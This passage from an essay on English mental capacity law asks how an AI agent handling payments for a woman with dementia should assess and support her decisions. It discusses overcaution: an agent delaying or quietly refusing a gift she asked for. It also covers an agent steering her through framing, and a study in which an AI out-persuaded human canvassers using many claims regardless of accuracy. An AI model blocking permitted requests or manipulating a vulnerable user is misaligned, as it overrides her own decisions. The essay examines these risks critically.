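Landmark Chambers argue that the longitudinal view conflicts with the Act. If a judge accepts that a person sometimes has capacity, an order that lets carers assume incapacity reverses the presumption in section 1. It also weakens the required causal link, because the impairment must cause an inability to make this decision now. Section 5, which protects carers from liability, requires them to take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity in relation to "the matter in question". Giving weight to the person's views under section 4 doesn't fix this, because section 4 applies only to people who lack capacity, and a person who has capacity is entitled to make the decision herself.

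(The article also reads Newton as having refused to treat CDM's care as a macro-decision. The judgment is explicit that he did treat it as one, so he belongs on the other side of the argument.)

The article acknowledges a difficulty with its own position. Some people stay calm, and so keep their capacity, only because others control where they go and whom they meet. While they are calm, they may refuse those controls, and their carers must then let them enter the situation that will take away their capacity. Lieven's worry about care workers is also valid, because an order that nobody can follow protects neither the person's safety nor her freedom.

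The Court of Appeal has allowed capacity to be assessed with some generality. Newton quotes its ruling in *Re M* that where a decision recurs daily or repeatedly, the question is whether the person can make "a decision of that kind". This supports assessing capacity for a kind of decision, such as buying groceries, but it doesn't imply that someone who can make that kind of decision on most days lacks capacity for it every day.

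The three leading cases also rest on different reasons, some stronger than others. Newton relied on how one decision about diabetes alters the next, which is a fact about the decisions themselves. Frequency and urgency, which mattered to Hedley, are weaker grounds because many frequent decisions hardly affect one another. Workability, which mattered most to Lieven, depends on who does the checking and might change if checking became easier.

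Applying these rulings to Mrs A's agent is again an inference. Her grocery decisions are frequent but mostly independent, since a bad choice on Monday does not spoil Thursday's order. Her gifts are linked, because they all come out of the same £1,500. A single £20 donation is trivial, but twenty of them in a month cost as much as the gift in question. An agent should therefore keep a running total and tell her what it is. Concluding that she can't manage "finances", and taking away her decisions about groceries, birthday presents and the cat charity together, would go much further. PWK did lose control of his finances in this way, but only after a High Court judge had heard a psychiatrist questioned at length.

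### Orders made in advance

Judges can use a narrower tool, the anticipatory declaration, for a person who has capacity now but may lose it. It states in advance that certain acts will be lawful if she loses capacity in defined circumstances. In *Guy's and St Thomas' v R* (2020), R was pregnant and able to decide about the birth, but at substantial risk of losing capacity during labour. Hayden accepted that the court could make a declaration to cover that event. As 39 Essex Chambers note, he also held that only the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, a residual power outside the Act, could authorise depriving her of liberty while she lacked capacity.

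Such orders depend on a sign that the people present can recognise, and labour is a very clear one. In *Wakefield v DN* (2019), Cobb made an order for a man whose care plan described what triggered the "meltdowns" in which he lost capacity. In *Leicestershire v P* (2024), Theis refused to make one. The suggested signs, such as unusual behaviour or heightened arousal, could cover too many situations, and home carers would have struggled to tell when P had dissociated far enough to lose capacity.

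The most recent ruling of this kind, *Darlington*, appeared in the specialist law reports in October 2025. AW was 18, with autism and complex post-traumatic stress disorder, and had repeatedly been in serious danger from self-harm and from not eating. A psychiatrist who had seen her three times wrote that her losses of capacity were predictable, and that staff could apply an anticipatory declaration if they had "clear, objective criteria" and continuing training. After he gave evidence, all the parties agreed that he had not established clearly enough when she would lose capacity. Henke found that AW had capacity in every relevant area and declined to make the declaration. By then AW had been before the courts for a year, under interim orders that restricted her liberty. Those orders rested on a provisional finding of incapacity while everyone waited for better evidence.

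Henke left future crises to sections 5 and 6 of the Act, which protect carers who reasonably believe, at the time, that the person lacks capacity and that what they do is in her best interests. 39 Essex Chambers describe "reasonable belief" as the law's code for "we do not expect perfection, but a coherent explanation". A model's probability score would hardly be a coherent explanation without an account of what Mrs A could not understand or weigh.

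The cases suggest that an agent would struggle to detect the moment when a person loses capacity. In CDM's case, counsel asked Beck for signs that would show when CDM was too distressed to decide. Beck could not give any reliable ones, because CDM could lose control of her emotions without appearing to. If an expert who had studied the patient closely could not identify reliable signs, a developer shouldn't assume that typing speed or an odd tone will reveal a loss of capacity.

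### Whether capacity will return, and how soon

Once someone has properly established that the person can't make the decision now, section 4(3) requires the decision-maker to consider whether the person is likely to have capacity for it at some time and, if so, when. The section requires the decision-maker to think about waiting, but not to wait. If the decision can wait and capacity is likely to return by Thursday, deciding on Tuesday will be hard to justify. Deciding at once is easier to justify when the matter is urgent, such as a burst pipe.

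How much waiting can help depends on the illness. Delirium is a state of confusion that often accompanies infection, surgery or a change of medication. It usually develops within hours or days, varies during the day, and often clears when doctors treat the cause. Marked swings in attention and alertness are a core diagnostic feature of dementia with Lewy bodies, but are less typical of Alzheimer's disease. If Mrs A changed sharply between Monday and Wednesday, delirium on top of her dementia would be the more likely explanation, and she would need a doctor more urgently than a decision about her donations.

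It can also be hard to arrange a time when a patient can think clearly. 39 Essex Chambers describe a 2026 case about a hospital patient, RH, whose sedation, delirium and fluctuating consciousness led to a request for further evidence on his capacity. On 24 March staff stopped his sedative for a few hours, but restarted it after he said he was in pain. Waiting until such a patient can think clearly may mean leaving him in pain.

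Capacity for a given decision has a threshold, so a person's alertness can vary a good deal without changing whether they have capacity. Mrs A might have the capacity to buy groceries even on her worst evening but lack the capacity to sell her house even on her best morning. The gift might lie in between, so that she has the capacity to make it at some times of day but not at others.

Two different test results do not prove that a person's capacity has changed. If Mrs A had capacity on both days and took a test that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the two results would still differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An agent that tested her daily would soon record many apparent changes in capacity, many of them due to test error. To show real fluctuation, an assessor needs repeated observations and an explanation for the changes, such as confusion that comes with an infection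 and clears after treatment.

### Twenty requests a day

A human assessor might see Mrs A twice a year, while her agent might handle twenty requests a day. The most literal way to apply time-specificity would be to test her capacity for each request.

Suppose she has capacity for everything she asks, and the test has a specificity of 99%. At 20 checks a day, it makes 600 checks over a 30-day month and raises, on average, 600 × 0.01 = 6 false alarms. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The table includes the specificities from the Swiss ward study by Fassassi and colleagues for comparison, but those came from single assessments of hospital patients rather than a stream of payments.

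| Specificity | False alarms in 30 days | Days with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 91.6% (the questionnaire on the Swiss ward) | 50 | 83% |
| 96.5% (the experienced clinicians there) | 21 | 51% |
| 99% | 6 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 2% |

Limiting false alarms to one a year would require a test with a specificity of about 99.99%, and there is no sign that anyone can assess capacity that accurately. At a specificity of 99%, about half of the test's alarms would be false, even if the person lacked capacity for 1% of her requests and the test caught 90% of those.

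The monthly total of six does not depend on the errors being independent, but the harm might. Independent errors would affect a birthday card one week and a taxi the next. But a model that misreads one habit, such as the way she writes about her late husband, would raise false alarms about the same few subjects each time, and she could never send flowers to his grave. Correlated errors can therefore take away one kind of decision altogether while overall accuracy still looks excellent.

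Frequent testing can also burden the person being tested. In *A Local Authority v AC* (2026), AC's family faced criminal charges over her marriage, and their lawyers wanted a new assessment of whether she had had capacity to marry. Hayden held that whether AC should undergo the assessment was itself a decision under the Act, which the Court of Protection should make if she could not. 39 Essex Chambers want to confine this ruling to its unusual context. They argue that the decision to assess ordinarily belongs to whoever needs to know whether they may act, because otherwise every assessment would require an earlier one of the person's capacity to decide whether to be assessed. They are probably right, and it would be absurd for an agent to need twenty preliminary checks before making twenty checks. But the ruling still shows that an assessment can have serious consequences for the person assessed.

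Alternatively, the agent could test only when something prompts it, such as an unusually large payment or the same order placed for the fourth time. If two requests a month prompted a test with 99% specificity, Mrs A would face a false alarm about once every four years. False alarms would actually be more frequent, because unusual requests are harder to judge. Testing only when prompted also fits the presumption of capacity better, since the agent leaves her alone unless it has a reason to test her.

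Triggers can lead to the mistake in the first CDM ruling, where an unusual choice is treated as proof that the person lacks capacity rather than as a reason to check. They also miss decisions that look sensible. Beck warned that CDM's acceptance of treatment did not necessarily show capacity, because it might come from the dependent side of her personality. Similarly, Mrs A might agree to every renewal and upgrade a company offers her without understanding any of them, and a trigger set to catch odd requests would miss them all. It would also miss her gift rising by £20 a month until it reached £400.

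Developers could instead sort decisions by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily she could undo it. Groceries would go through without a check. A £50 present might need only a sentence showing the amount and the recipient. The agent would bring in a human before selling the house or cancelling her insurance. In a rough parallel from human care, 39 Essex Chambers announced a guidance note in June 2026 for care homes and supported living that covers the difference between considering capacity informally, as part of good care, and formally recording a determination. Most of an agent's decisions, like most decisions in a care home, won't need a formal record.

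Sorting by stakes has the advantage of requiring no opinion about Mrs A's mind. If every customer has to confirm a large new monthly payment, she is treated like everyone else. Applying that rule only to customers with a dementia diagnosis would be a status test. High stakes can justify asking earlier and more carefully, but they do not lower the standard of proof for taking the decision away.

Reversibility needs more care than developers usually give it. A monthly payment can be cancelled at any time, but money already sent may not come back, and a person who has forgotten the payment will not cancel it. Reversibility therefore depends on whether this user is likely to notice the mistake and correct it. For the gift, a monthly reminder stating the amount would do more to keep the decision reversible than a capacity test on the first day.

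On balance, the agent should start with the stakes of a decision, use triggers mainly within the more serious classes, and have a person do any assessment. At least one trigger, sudden confusion, should apply whatever the request, because someone who was lucid yesterday and can't follow a sentence today may be ill even if she has only ordered milk.

### Holding the gift until morning

Suppose Mrs A asks for the £400 gift at ten in the evening. She has asked the agent what day it is three times in the past hour, and the next payment to the charity goes out in nine days. The agent tells her it has noted the request and will bring it up again after breakfast.

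Waiting until morning lets her decide at a better time if she is tired or confused in the evenings. If a caller has just frightened her, it also gives her the night to calm down. The charity loses nothing, since no money was due before morning. If she gives the same instruction at nine, with reasons, most of the doubt is gone and the agent can set up the payment.

If she has forgotten the request by morning, the agent should remind her what she asked for and show her the figures again, because forgetting a request is not the same as withdrawing it. Otherwise, postponing a request until a person with a poor memory forgets it would amount to refusing it without telling her.

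Repeatedly postponing a decision can bias the outcome. Suppose Mrs A wants to make the gift and has capacity to decide on it most mornings, but on one morning in five she is muddled and says no. If the agent asks on five successive mornings and treats the first "no" as final, the chance that the gift fails is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An agent that kept asking until it heard "yes" would be biased towards making the gift. The agent therefore needs a limit on postponements, set before the first one, and one is probably enough. After that, the agent should either carry out the instruction or pass the question to a person.

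The payment date gives a fairly clear point at which delay becomes refusal. Up to the ninth day, waiting leaves every option open. When that day passes and £20 goes out instead of £400, Mrs A loses the chance to give the other £380 that month, although nobody has shown that she was unable to decide. Over a year, the agent would withhold £4,560. Some requests reach that point much sooner. If the charity's appeal closes at midnight, holding her donation until morning amounts to refusing it.

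She could give the agent better authority to wait by agreeing to the delay beforehand. On a good day she might tell it to hold any new payment above £100 that she requests after nine in the evening, and to ask her again the next day. The agent would be following her instruction and would not need to guess at her state of mind. She could change the rule whenever she liked.

Conflicting instructions are harder to handle, as when Mrs A sets up the gift on a clear Monday morning and cancels it on a confused Thursday night. Software normally follows the latest instruction, but the Act doesn't give a decision priority just for being later, and cancelling is also a decision she might lack capacity to make. However, the Act presumes that she has capacity, and stopping a payment is easy to reverse. The agent should probably stop the payment at once, tell her it has, and ask her again on Friday, before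 the first of the month.

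## Helping the person decide before anyone decides for them

When the agent waits until Friday to ask Mrs A again, it does what the law expects of anyone who doubts her capacity. Section 1(3) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires people to give her all practicable help to decide before they find that she lacks capacity. If an assessor questions Mrs A in a noisy room, late in the day and without the figures in front of her, her bad answers prove very little about her capacity.

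What is practicable depends on the person, the decision and the time available. In a medical emergency, it may mean only telling the patient what is happening and why. Much more is practicable when a decision about a gift is due in nine days. The duty also covers people who won't engage. Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen (2025), in *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update*, quote a 2020 judgment about experts who hit a "brick wall" with the person they are assessing. The judge, Poole, suggested that the experts might work with others to find another approach, and said that failing to help the person engage would be contrary to section 1(3). So if Mrs A answers an agent irritably, or not at all, the agent can't record a failed test without first trying another way to help her engage.

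### The steps in the Code

The Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice* (2007) has a whole chapter on ways of helping. Most are things a considerate relative would do anyway:

- use simple language, break difficult information into smaller points and repeat them if necessary
- show pictures or objects
- choose a quiet place, and the time of day when the person is most alert
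- take one decision at a time, and challenge deadlines that aren't necessary
- find out whether the person would like someone she trusts to be there.

The Code warns that having a companion present may make some people more anxious or affect their ability to choose freely, so the helper should first find out what the person thinks of the idea. An agent that copies in Mrs A's daughter "for support" without asking Mrs A has skipped this step. The Code also advises against giving more detail than the person needs.

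In one of the Code's invented scenarios, Mr Jackson is making noises and gestures after a traffic accident, and hospital staff conclude that he lacks capacity. A nurse then recognises the gestures as sign language, and he proves able to decide about further treatment. The staff had mistaken their own failure to communicate for his lack of capacity. In another scenario, Mrs Thomas, who has Alzheimer's disease, must choose between a flower show, a pottery class and a DVD. She is reluctant to disturb her routine until the care assistant assures her that she can miss one pottery class without losing her place. An agent that only repeated the three options in simpler words would not have discovered that worry.

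Walter's scenario is the closest to Mrs A's. He has dementia and can't always remember his great-grandchildren's names, but he wants to buy each of them premium bonds, a kind of savings product. His solicitor assesses him and is satisfied that he can make this decision. The Code also says that notebooks, photographs and voice recorders can help people retain information. If Mrs A needs a sheet of paper with four figures on it to think about the charity, she is entitled to one, and needing it isn't evidence that she lacks capacity.

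### Taking part after capacity is lost

The duty to help continues after a finding of incapacity. Section 4(4) requires the decision-maker, so far as reasonably practicable, to permit and encourage the person to take part as fully as possible in the decision, and to improve the person's ability to do so. The Code gives the example of Jane, who has a learning disability and can't decide which group home to move to. Her advocate visits the homes with her and takes photographs, then uses the photographs to help her work out which home she prefers. Someone else makes the decision, taking Jane's preference into account.

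Cobb said much the same about Stitch, the woman with a mild intellectual disability whose capacity seemed to come and go. After finding that she lacked capacity, he directed that, within the limits of her support plan, those working with her must respect her autonomy and encourage her decision-making. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *‘Stitch,’ capacity and complexity* quotes these closing directions.

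Once an attorney takes over the question of the gift, section 4(4) suggests that an AI agent should keep showing Mrs A the options and recording what she says about them, even though her answer no longer settles the matter. It would probably be a mistake for the agent to message only the attorney, although that is the obvious design.

### Ireland's decision-making assistants

In England and Wales, the help that section 1(3) requires comes from whoever is around. Ireland has made it a formal role, in line with the UN disability convention's emphasis on support. Under the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, a person who thinks her capacity is or may soon be in question can appoint another adult as her decision-making assistant. The assistant gathers and explains information and helps her reach a decision, express it and see it carried out, but the decision remains hers. Other arrangements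 under the Act give the helper more power, as the table shows. The table's numbers come from Hayes Solicitors' guide, *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, and run from April 2023.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making assistance agreement | the person, with help | 202 |
| Co-decision-making agreement | the person and a co-decision-maker, jointly | 185 |
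| Decision-making representation order | a representative appointed by a court | 2,014 |
| Enduring power of attorney | an attorney, once the person has lost capacity | 5,422 |

The scheme started slowly. The Act commenced on 26 April 2023, and the figures the minister gave the Irish parliament that December included seven registered assistance agreements (Oireachtas, 2023). There are far more now, but the two arrangements that leave the person a share in the decision still make up only about 5% of all arrangements. Hayes suggests that few people know about them. Families who already help informally may also see no reason to sign anything, in which case the figures understate how much support people get. *Minister of State Higgins welcomes independent report* (gov.ie) also says that powers of attorney and court orders account for nearly all of the arrangements.

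An AI agent could not be an assistant under the Irish rules, because the assistant must be an adult. But the Irish division of roles would make a good specification for an AI agent. An agent that explains the gift, recommends a sum and then pays it can move from assistant to co-decision-maker to representative within one conversation, and Mrs A would have agreed only to an assistant.

### What an AI agent can add

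An agent's most obvious advantage is that it can explain the £400 as many times as she needs, in different words each time, without losing patience. Vossberg and colleagues' small study gives some reason to think this would help. Understanding was the only ability on which their patients measurably fell short, and it is also the one that a better explanation is most likely to improve. An agent can also bring the question back in the morning and replay what she said last time.

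Playing back Monday's recording can remind Mrs A of her own reason, that she has nobody to leave her money to. The agent should play her actual words, including any doubts, because a paraphrase may give her a reason she never had. For example, it might turn "I like the cats" into a wish to leave a legacy for animal welfare.

There is still little evidence that AI helps people decide. In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) built a website with three AI assistants for recording wishes about end-of-life treatment. One assistant interviews users about their values, another answers medical questions from a database that physicians had checked, and the third goes through the consequences of each option. They compared the site with and without the assistants in a study of 12 people. With the assistants, participants explored their values more, knew more and felt more confident about their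 decisions, and 11 of the 12 preferred that version.

Twelve is a small sample, and the site is for people planning ahead of any loss of capacity, so the results can't show that it would help someone who already struggles to decide. Confidence is also a poor measure of capacity, because someone who has misunderstood the choice may still feel very confident.

Stitch's history better shows how support can work for someone with an intellectual disability, although she is only one person and her helpers were human. According to the Court of Protection's judgment, she took part in programmes supervised by an occupational therapist and a psychologist. By April 2021 an expert thought she could decide where to live and what care to have, and by May 2023 the expert thought she could also make decisions about contact with other people and using the internet. Cobb ended the case that June on the basis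 of this evidence, but staff began to doubt her capacity again almost immediately.

Part of the explanation may be that Stitch had learned how to pass assessments. After years of them, she used words such as "vulnerability" and "risk" in the right places, which led assessors to overrate her understanding. When a social worker asked further questions, she could not explain why certain actions were a risk to her. An agent that went over the gift with Mrs A every morning might unintentionally train her in the same way, by teaching her that saying "I'll have £1,100 left" ends the conversation. Whoever assesses her should therefore ask something she has not rehearsed, such as what she would do if the boiler broke in a month when the £400 had already gone.

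### If she can decide only with the agent's help

Suppose Mrs A can discuss the gift sensibly with the agent's summary on the screen, and can't without it. Does she have capacity?

Stitch's case came close to this question. Her decisions seemed capable while a restrictive support plan was in place, but when it ended her decision-making "went off the rails". Her barrister asked Cobb to declare that she had capacity to decide about her home and care, provided that a compulsory support plan was always in place, but he refused. He took "for himself" in section 2 to mean deciding from one's own values and reasoning, without relying on others to make the decision or "materially contribute" to it. He thought a person who would lose capacity whenever she decided without support was unable to make her own decisions. He also did not accept that a compulsory and restrictive regime was the kind of help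 section 1(3) requires. Ruck Keene and colleagues now advise reading the Code's chapter on support subject to his remarks.

Taken literally, "materially contribute" would cover anyone who has followed an accountant's advice, and the Code encourages people to discuss decisions with those they trust. But Cobb was dealing with a continuous, compulsory regime. A summary that Mrs A can ask for and close is much more like Walter's photographs. No court has ruled on this in the cases described here, so the comparison is an inference, but it seems fairly safe as long as the agent only supplies and arranges information.

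The agent's help is less safe once it weighs the information for her. She has used the information herself if she draws her own conclusion from the figures the agent shows her, but she hasn't shown that she can if her only reason is that the agent thinks it's fine. Plenty of capable people defer to an adviser, but they can usually say what they are handing over and why they trust the adviser. One check is for a human to put the same facts to her in different words and a different order, with the agent switched off but the figures on paper. The choice is probably hers if she makes it again for much the same reasons, but there is cause for doubt if she agrees with whoever spoke last.

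A person can have capacity to make a decision and still need help to carry it out safely. Chambers and Partners' *Re W a case about capacity autonomy and support* describes a 2025 ruling that a 32-year-old woman with a learning disability had capacity to marry and to have sexual relationships. The court recognised that she was still vulnerable and would need support to exercise that capacity safely. Similarly, Mrs A might be able to choose a charity but still need an agent to check that the bank details belong to it.

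The answer can change when the agent is unavailable, because the test applies at the time she has to decide. A gift she set up on Monday with the agent's help remains valid if the service fails on Tuesday. If a new decision comes up during the failure, the first step is to wait, if possible, and the next is to try other help, such as a printed sheet or a neighbour who reads the figures aloud. Only if neither works might someone conclude that she can't make this decision now. A relative who switched the agent off and then declared her incapable would not have taken all practicable steps.

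Someone's legal power to decide could depend on a subscription, which is uncomfortable. If the maker withdrew the product, Mrs A might lose capacity for decisions she managed last week, without any change in her brain. Printing the summaries would reduce this risk cheaply. The monthly gift is harder because she must be able to reconsider it for as long as it runs. If only the agent's reminders keep her aware of it, she needs continuous support. That makes her position somewhat more like Stitch's, though nobody is compelling her to accept the support.

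### When the helper steers the choice

A social worker told Hsu and colleagues about a patient who said nothing during a consultation and chose to receive every treatment. The patient's shocked family kept asking questions afterwards and found that the patient wanted to die with dignity. The patient then changed the decision. This may well have been good support, but a family that pressed a silent patient until the answer changed could leave a very similar record.

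An agent can influence Mrs A's choice without pressuring her, through the way it describes the cost. The larger gift costs about £13 a day, which is £4,800 a year, or more than a quarter of her pension. These figures are all accurate, but the first makes the gift sound small and the last makes it sound reckless. Under the Department for Constitutional Affairs' Code, helpers should give the same information in a balanced way for every option. For Mrs A, that means showing the yearly cost and the money left over for both the £20 and the £400 gift. The choice of options would still have some influence, since adding a £100 gift would probably draw some people towards the middle.

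The Code also tells helpers not to use excessive persuasion or "undue pressure", and refers to two cases on undue influence. In *Re T* (1992), a woman refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that doctors could treat her despite the refusal, partly because of her mother's influence. *Etridge* (2001) concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. A person who wants to undo such a transaction can prove the pressure directly. Or she can show that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. A court may then infer undue influence unless the other side produces evidence that she acted freely.

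This law protects people who have capacity, so it can help Mrs A when the Mental Capacity Act doesn't. She trusts the agent with her money, and a gift that grows twentyfold calls for an explanation. If the charity had built the agent or was paying its maker, she might have an arguable claim. If nobody behind the agent gained anything, the doctrine fits less well, and it is unclear whether a court would treat trust in software as trust in the company that runs it.

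*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tests how strongly an agent could steer someone if its operator wanted it to, using donations to Save the Children. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and had each chat by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

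The participants were adults who had signed up for online studies and passed a check that they were engaging with the task, so this is evidence about able adults only. People with dementia might be easier to persuade, because they find it harder to argue back, or harder to persuade, because they lose track of the arguments. The conversations were between strangers, over a single pound, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. That is less reassuring for a monthly payment, which continues after the persuasion wears off unless somebody cancels it.

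The preprint's other experiments, on political opinions, suggest why the AI did well. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for elite debaters, and the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their minds. Accuracy seemed to matter little, and participants mostly could not tell when claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 50 words a reply and made it wait about 90 seconds, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods.

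The Code also recommends short, slow messages for someone who is easily confused, so limiting the agent in this way would serve both purposes. But the limited AI was still about as persuasive as those coached debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Before a new £400 monthly payment starts, it would be safer for a person with no stake in the gift to put the choice to Mrs A again in different words.

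## Weighing wishes, feelings, beliefs and values

Suppose that Mrs A has had all this help and still can't weigh the cost of the gift, and that her Alzheimer's disease is the reason. Someone else must now decide about the £400, and must do so in her best interests. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* doesn't define that phrase. Section 4 sets out what the decision-maker has to do before reaching a conclusion:

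- avoid deciding merely on the basis of the person's age or appearance, or of a condition or behaviour that might lead others to unjustified assumptions about her interests (4(1))
- consider all the relevant circumstances (4(2)), meaning those the decision-maker is aware of and could reasonably regard as relevant (4(11))
- consider whether she is likely to have capacity for the decision later, and when (4(3))
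- permit and encourage her to take part (4(4))
- in decisions about life-sustaining treatment, not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death (4(5))
- consider her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and the other factors she would be likely to consider (4(6))
- take into account the views of certain people around her, if it is practicable and appropriate to consult them (4(7)).

Attorneys have the same duties (4(8)). Anyone other than a court complies if they take these steps and reasonably believe the decision is in the person's best interests (4(9)). Two careful people could therefore choose different sums for Mrs A and both comply.

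The definition of relevant circumstances fits an AI agent badly. A carer is aware of what she has seen and heard, but an agent with access to fifteen years of email is arguably aware of all of it, including a quarrel with the daughter in 2014. No court has considered the point. The definition should probably be read as limited mainly by what it is reasonable to regard as relevant, so a decision-maker who asks the agent for help should get the few messages that bear on the gift and not the whole archive.

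### What she wished and what she would wish

Section 4(6) covers three kinds of material, as far as the decision-maker can reasonably find them out:

- (a) what the person wants and feels now, and what she wanted and felt in the past, especially anything relevant that she wrote down while she had capacity
- (b) the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision if she had capacity
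- (c) the other factors she would be likely to consider if she were able to.

Paragraph (a) concerns facts about what Mrs A wanted in the past and what she wants this morning. Her present wish counts even though she lacks capacity, because only the written statement has to date from a time when she had it. Paragraphs (b) and (c) concern how she would make this decision if she had capacity. Nobody can observe that, so any answer is an inference.

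An AI system can easily blur this difference. A letter in which she wrote that animals matter more to her than leaving money behind is evidence under (a), and anyone can read it. The system's estimate that she would have chosen £60 belongs under (b) and (c), however accurate the system is. A screen that presents both as "Mrs A's wishes" would mislead the person who has to decide.

The Act doesn't rank the factors in the list. In the Court of Protection case *NT v FS*, the judge repeated this point but added that in a particular case one factor may have "magnetic importance" and even determine the outcome. The decision-maker then has to make what the court called a value judgment.

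### How judges supply the weights

Parliament did not say how much weight each factor in the checklist should carry, so judges have had to decide. *The Role of Wishes and Feelings in the Mental Capacity Act* (2017), a paper from the London barristers' chambers 5 Stone Buildings, traces how they began to do so. In *C v V* (2008), Judge Marshall asked why anyone should take such trouble to find out what a person wants unless the aim is to achieve it. She concluded that a wish "effectively gives rise to a presumption" in favour of following it if a person with full capacity might reasonably have it, it is physically practicable, and it is a responsible use of the person's resources. The decision-maker could then override the wish only if following it would do the person enough harm. In judging that, the decision-maker should also count the frustration and anger that people feel when others overrule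 them.

A few months later, in *Re P* (2009), Lewison broadly agreed with her but thought she had slightly overstated the case. He gave wishes great weight as one part of a balance sheet and preferred not to speak of presumptions.

Munby then gave what became the usual list, in a case about a will for an elderly woman whom a neighbour had financially abused, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Re M; ITW v Z* (2009). He held that the person's wishes are always a significant factor, but that nobody can fix their weight in advance. It may even differ between two topics for the same person. As 5 Stone Buildings quote him, it depends on all the circumstances, including:

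- how near the person is to having capacity, since her wishes count for more near the borderline
- how strong and consistent her views are
- how it may affect her to know that others are not following them
- how far they are rational, sensible, responsible and workable
- how far the court can accommodate them within its overall assessment of her best interests.

Munby called the last of these crucial, but it looks circular. The decision-maker weighs her wishes to find out what is in her best interests, and so can't use that conclusion to decide how much weight the wishes get. It makes more sense to read it as asking how much she would lose if she got her way, once everything else has been considered.

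The list rules out the easiest design for a developer, a score that gives present wishes a fixed weight, say 30%, for every user. Software could still gather evidence under each heading, such as how often Mrs A has asked for the larger gift and whether the amount has changed. But someone would have to justify the weights again for each decision.

### The patient's point of view

*Aintree v James* (2013) was the first case under the Act to reach the Supreme Court. Mr James was in a minimally conscious state, and his hospital wanted permission to withhold some life-saving treatments if he got worse. His family objected. Lady Hale said that the test exists "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". She said decision-makers must try to put themselves in the patient's place and ask what his attitude to the treatment is or would be. But she did not mean that his wishes must prevail.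 Baker (2026), in *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust*, quotes her remark that "we cannot always have what we want" and her warning that a patient's earlier views might have changed under the strain of his situation.

The hardest test of this approach was *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (Jackson, 2015). Mr B was 73 and had been mentally ill since his twenties. He heard the voices of angels and of the Virgin Mary. His foot was so badly infected that he would probably die within days unless surgeons amputated it. With the operation he might live for about three years, an estimate one doctor called a "very approximate guess". He lacked capacity to decide, partly because he believed the leg would heal if the staff let him use it. He had consistently refused the amputation for about a year.

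The hospital argued that Mr B's wishes deserved very little weight because they were bound up with the illness that took away his capacity. Even the Official Solicitor, who represented him, supported the operation on a very fine balance. Jackson went to the hospital, talked to Mr B for over an hour, and refused permission. He held that there is "no theoretical limit" to the weight an incapable person's wishes may carry, that automatically discounting them would be wrong in principle, and that a finding of incapacity is not an "off-switch" for someone's rights and freedoms.

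His reasoning also shows why the considerations on a balance sheet can't simply be counted. He listed four in favour of the operation and nine against, but the first of the four was that Mr B would otherwise die. Several of the nine came from Mr B's opposition. The staff would have to sedate him to overcome his resistance, and the loss of his foot would continually remind him that others had not respected his wishes. So his refusal counted in its own right and also because it would make the operation worse for him. The ruling applied only while he opposed the operation, so the surgeons could still operate if he changed his mind in time.

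A road accident left Paul Briggs, a police officer and army veteran, in a minimally conscious state and unable to express any wish. He had made no formal statement about treatment. In *Briggs* (2016), the court relied on his wife's knowledge of him and on remarks he had made about survivors of serious accidents. It concluded that he would not have wanted to go on living in such a condition, and allowed life support to be withdrawn against the views of his doctors and the Official Solicitor. According to 5 Stone Buildings, his inferred wish was at the heart of the decision.

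The woman most like Mrs A is Manuela Sykes, a lifelong political campaigner aged 89. 39 Essex Chambers' *Westminster City Council v Manuela Sykes* (2014) describes her history. After her dementia diagnosis in 2006, she made a living will that put quality of life above length of life. In 2011 she appointed an attorney to manage her money and wrote that she did not want him to sell her flat, where she wished to stay for as long as feasible. She later neglected herself, refused care and wandered, and her weight fell to 41 kg. By the time of the hearing she was in a nursing home, her short-term memory lasted less than a minute, and she kept saying that she wanted to go home.

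District Judge Eldergill met her and decided, on a fine balance, that she should have a month's trial at home. He accepted that the trial might cause her some distress, but without it the flat would be sold and she would never live there again. Unlike Mrs A's £20 and £400, her earlier writing and her present protests were consistent with each other.

### How often the person's wishes prevail

These cases don't show how often the person wins, because lawyers cite them for what they established. Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Over-ruling P's Strong Wishes in a Best Interests Decision* (2020) reports a hearing in which the judge, Hayden, overruled the person's wishes. A woman called LW was eager to tell him that she wanted to go home. Even her own barrister didn't support her wishes, and Hayden issued an injunction barring someone known as M from further contact with her. The observer,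 who had watched seven of Hayden's hearings since that May, found the result notable because Hayden was so committed to listening to people in LW's position.

Relatives, carers and health professionals make most best interests decisions without going to court. Some go by wider social norms, some by their own values, and some by what they think the person wanted before she lost capacity. In 2017 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, said that best interests decisions "regularly fail to give essentially any weight" to the person's wishes and feelings, as quoted by 5 Stone Buildings. If that is right, a model trained on everyday care records would learn to ignore wishes. A model trained on published judgments would learn mostly from bitter disputes, many of them about medical treatment and few about matters like a standing order.

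### Substituted judgment and best interests

When a court infers what the person would have wanted and acts on it, as in *Briggs*, it comes close to substituted judgment, the standard of deciding as the person would have decided if capable. English law doesn't use that standard as its test. In *Re G(TJ)* (2010), Mrs G could no longer decide whether to go on supporting her adult daughter, and nobody had asked her for money on that scale while she had capacity. Morgan found that she would have wanted the payments. He said that best interests was the ultimate test, but that a court may take the person's likely decision into account, and that where nothing weighed against it, Mrs G's likely wish would define her best interests.

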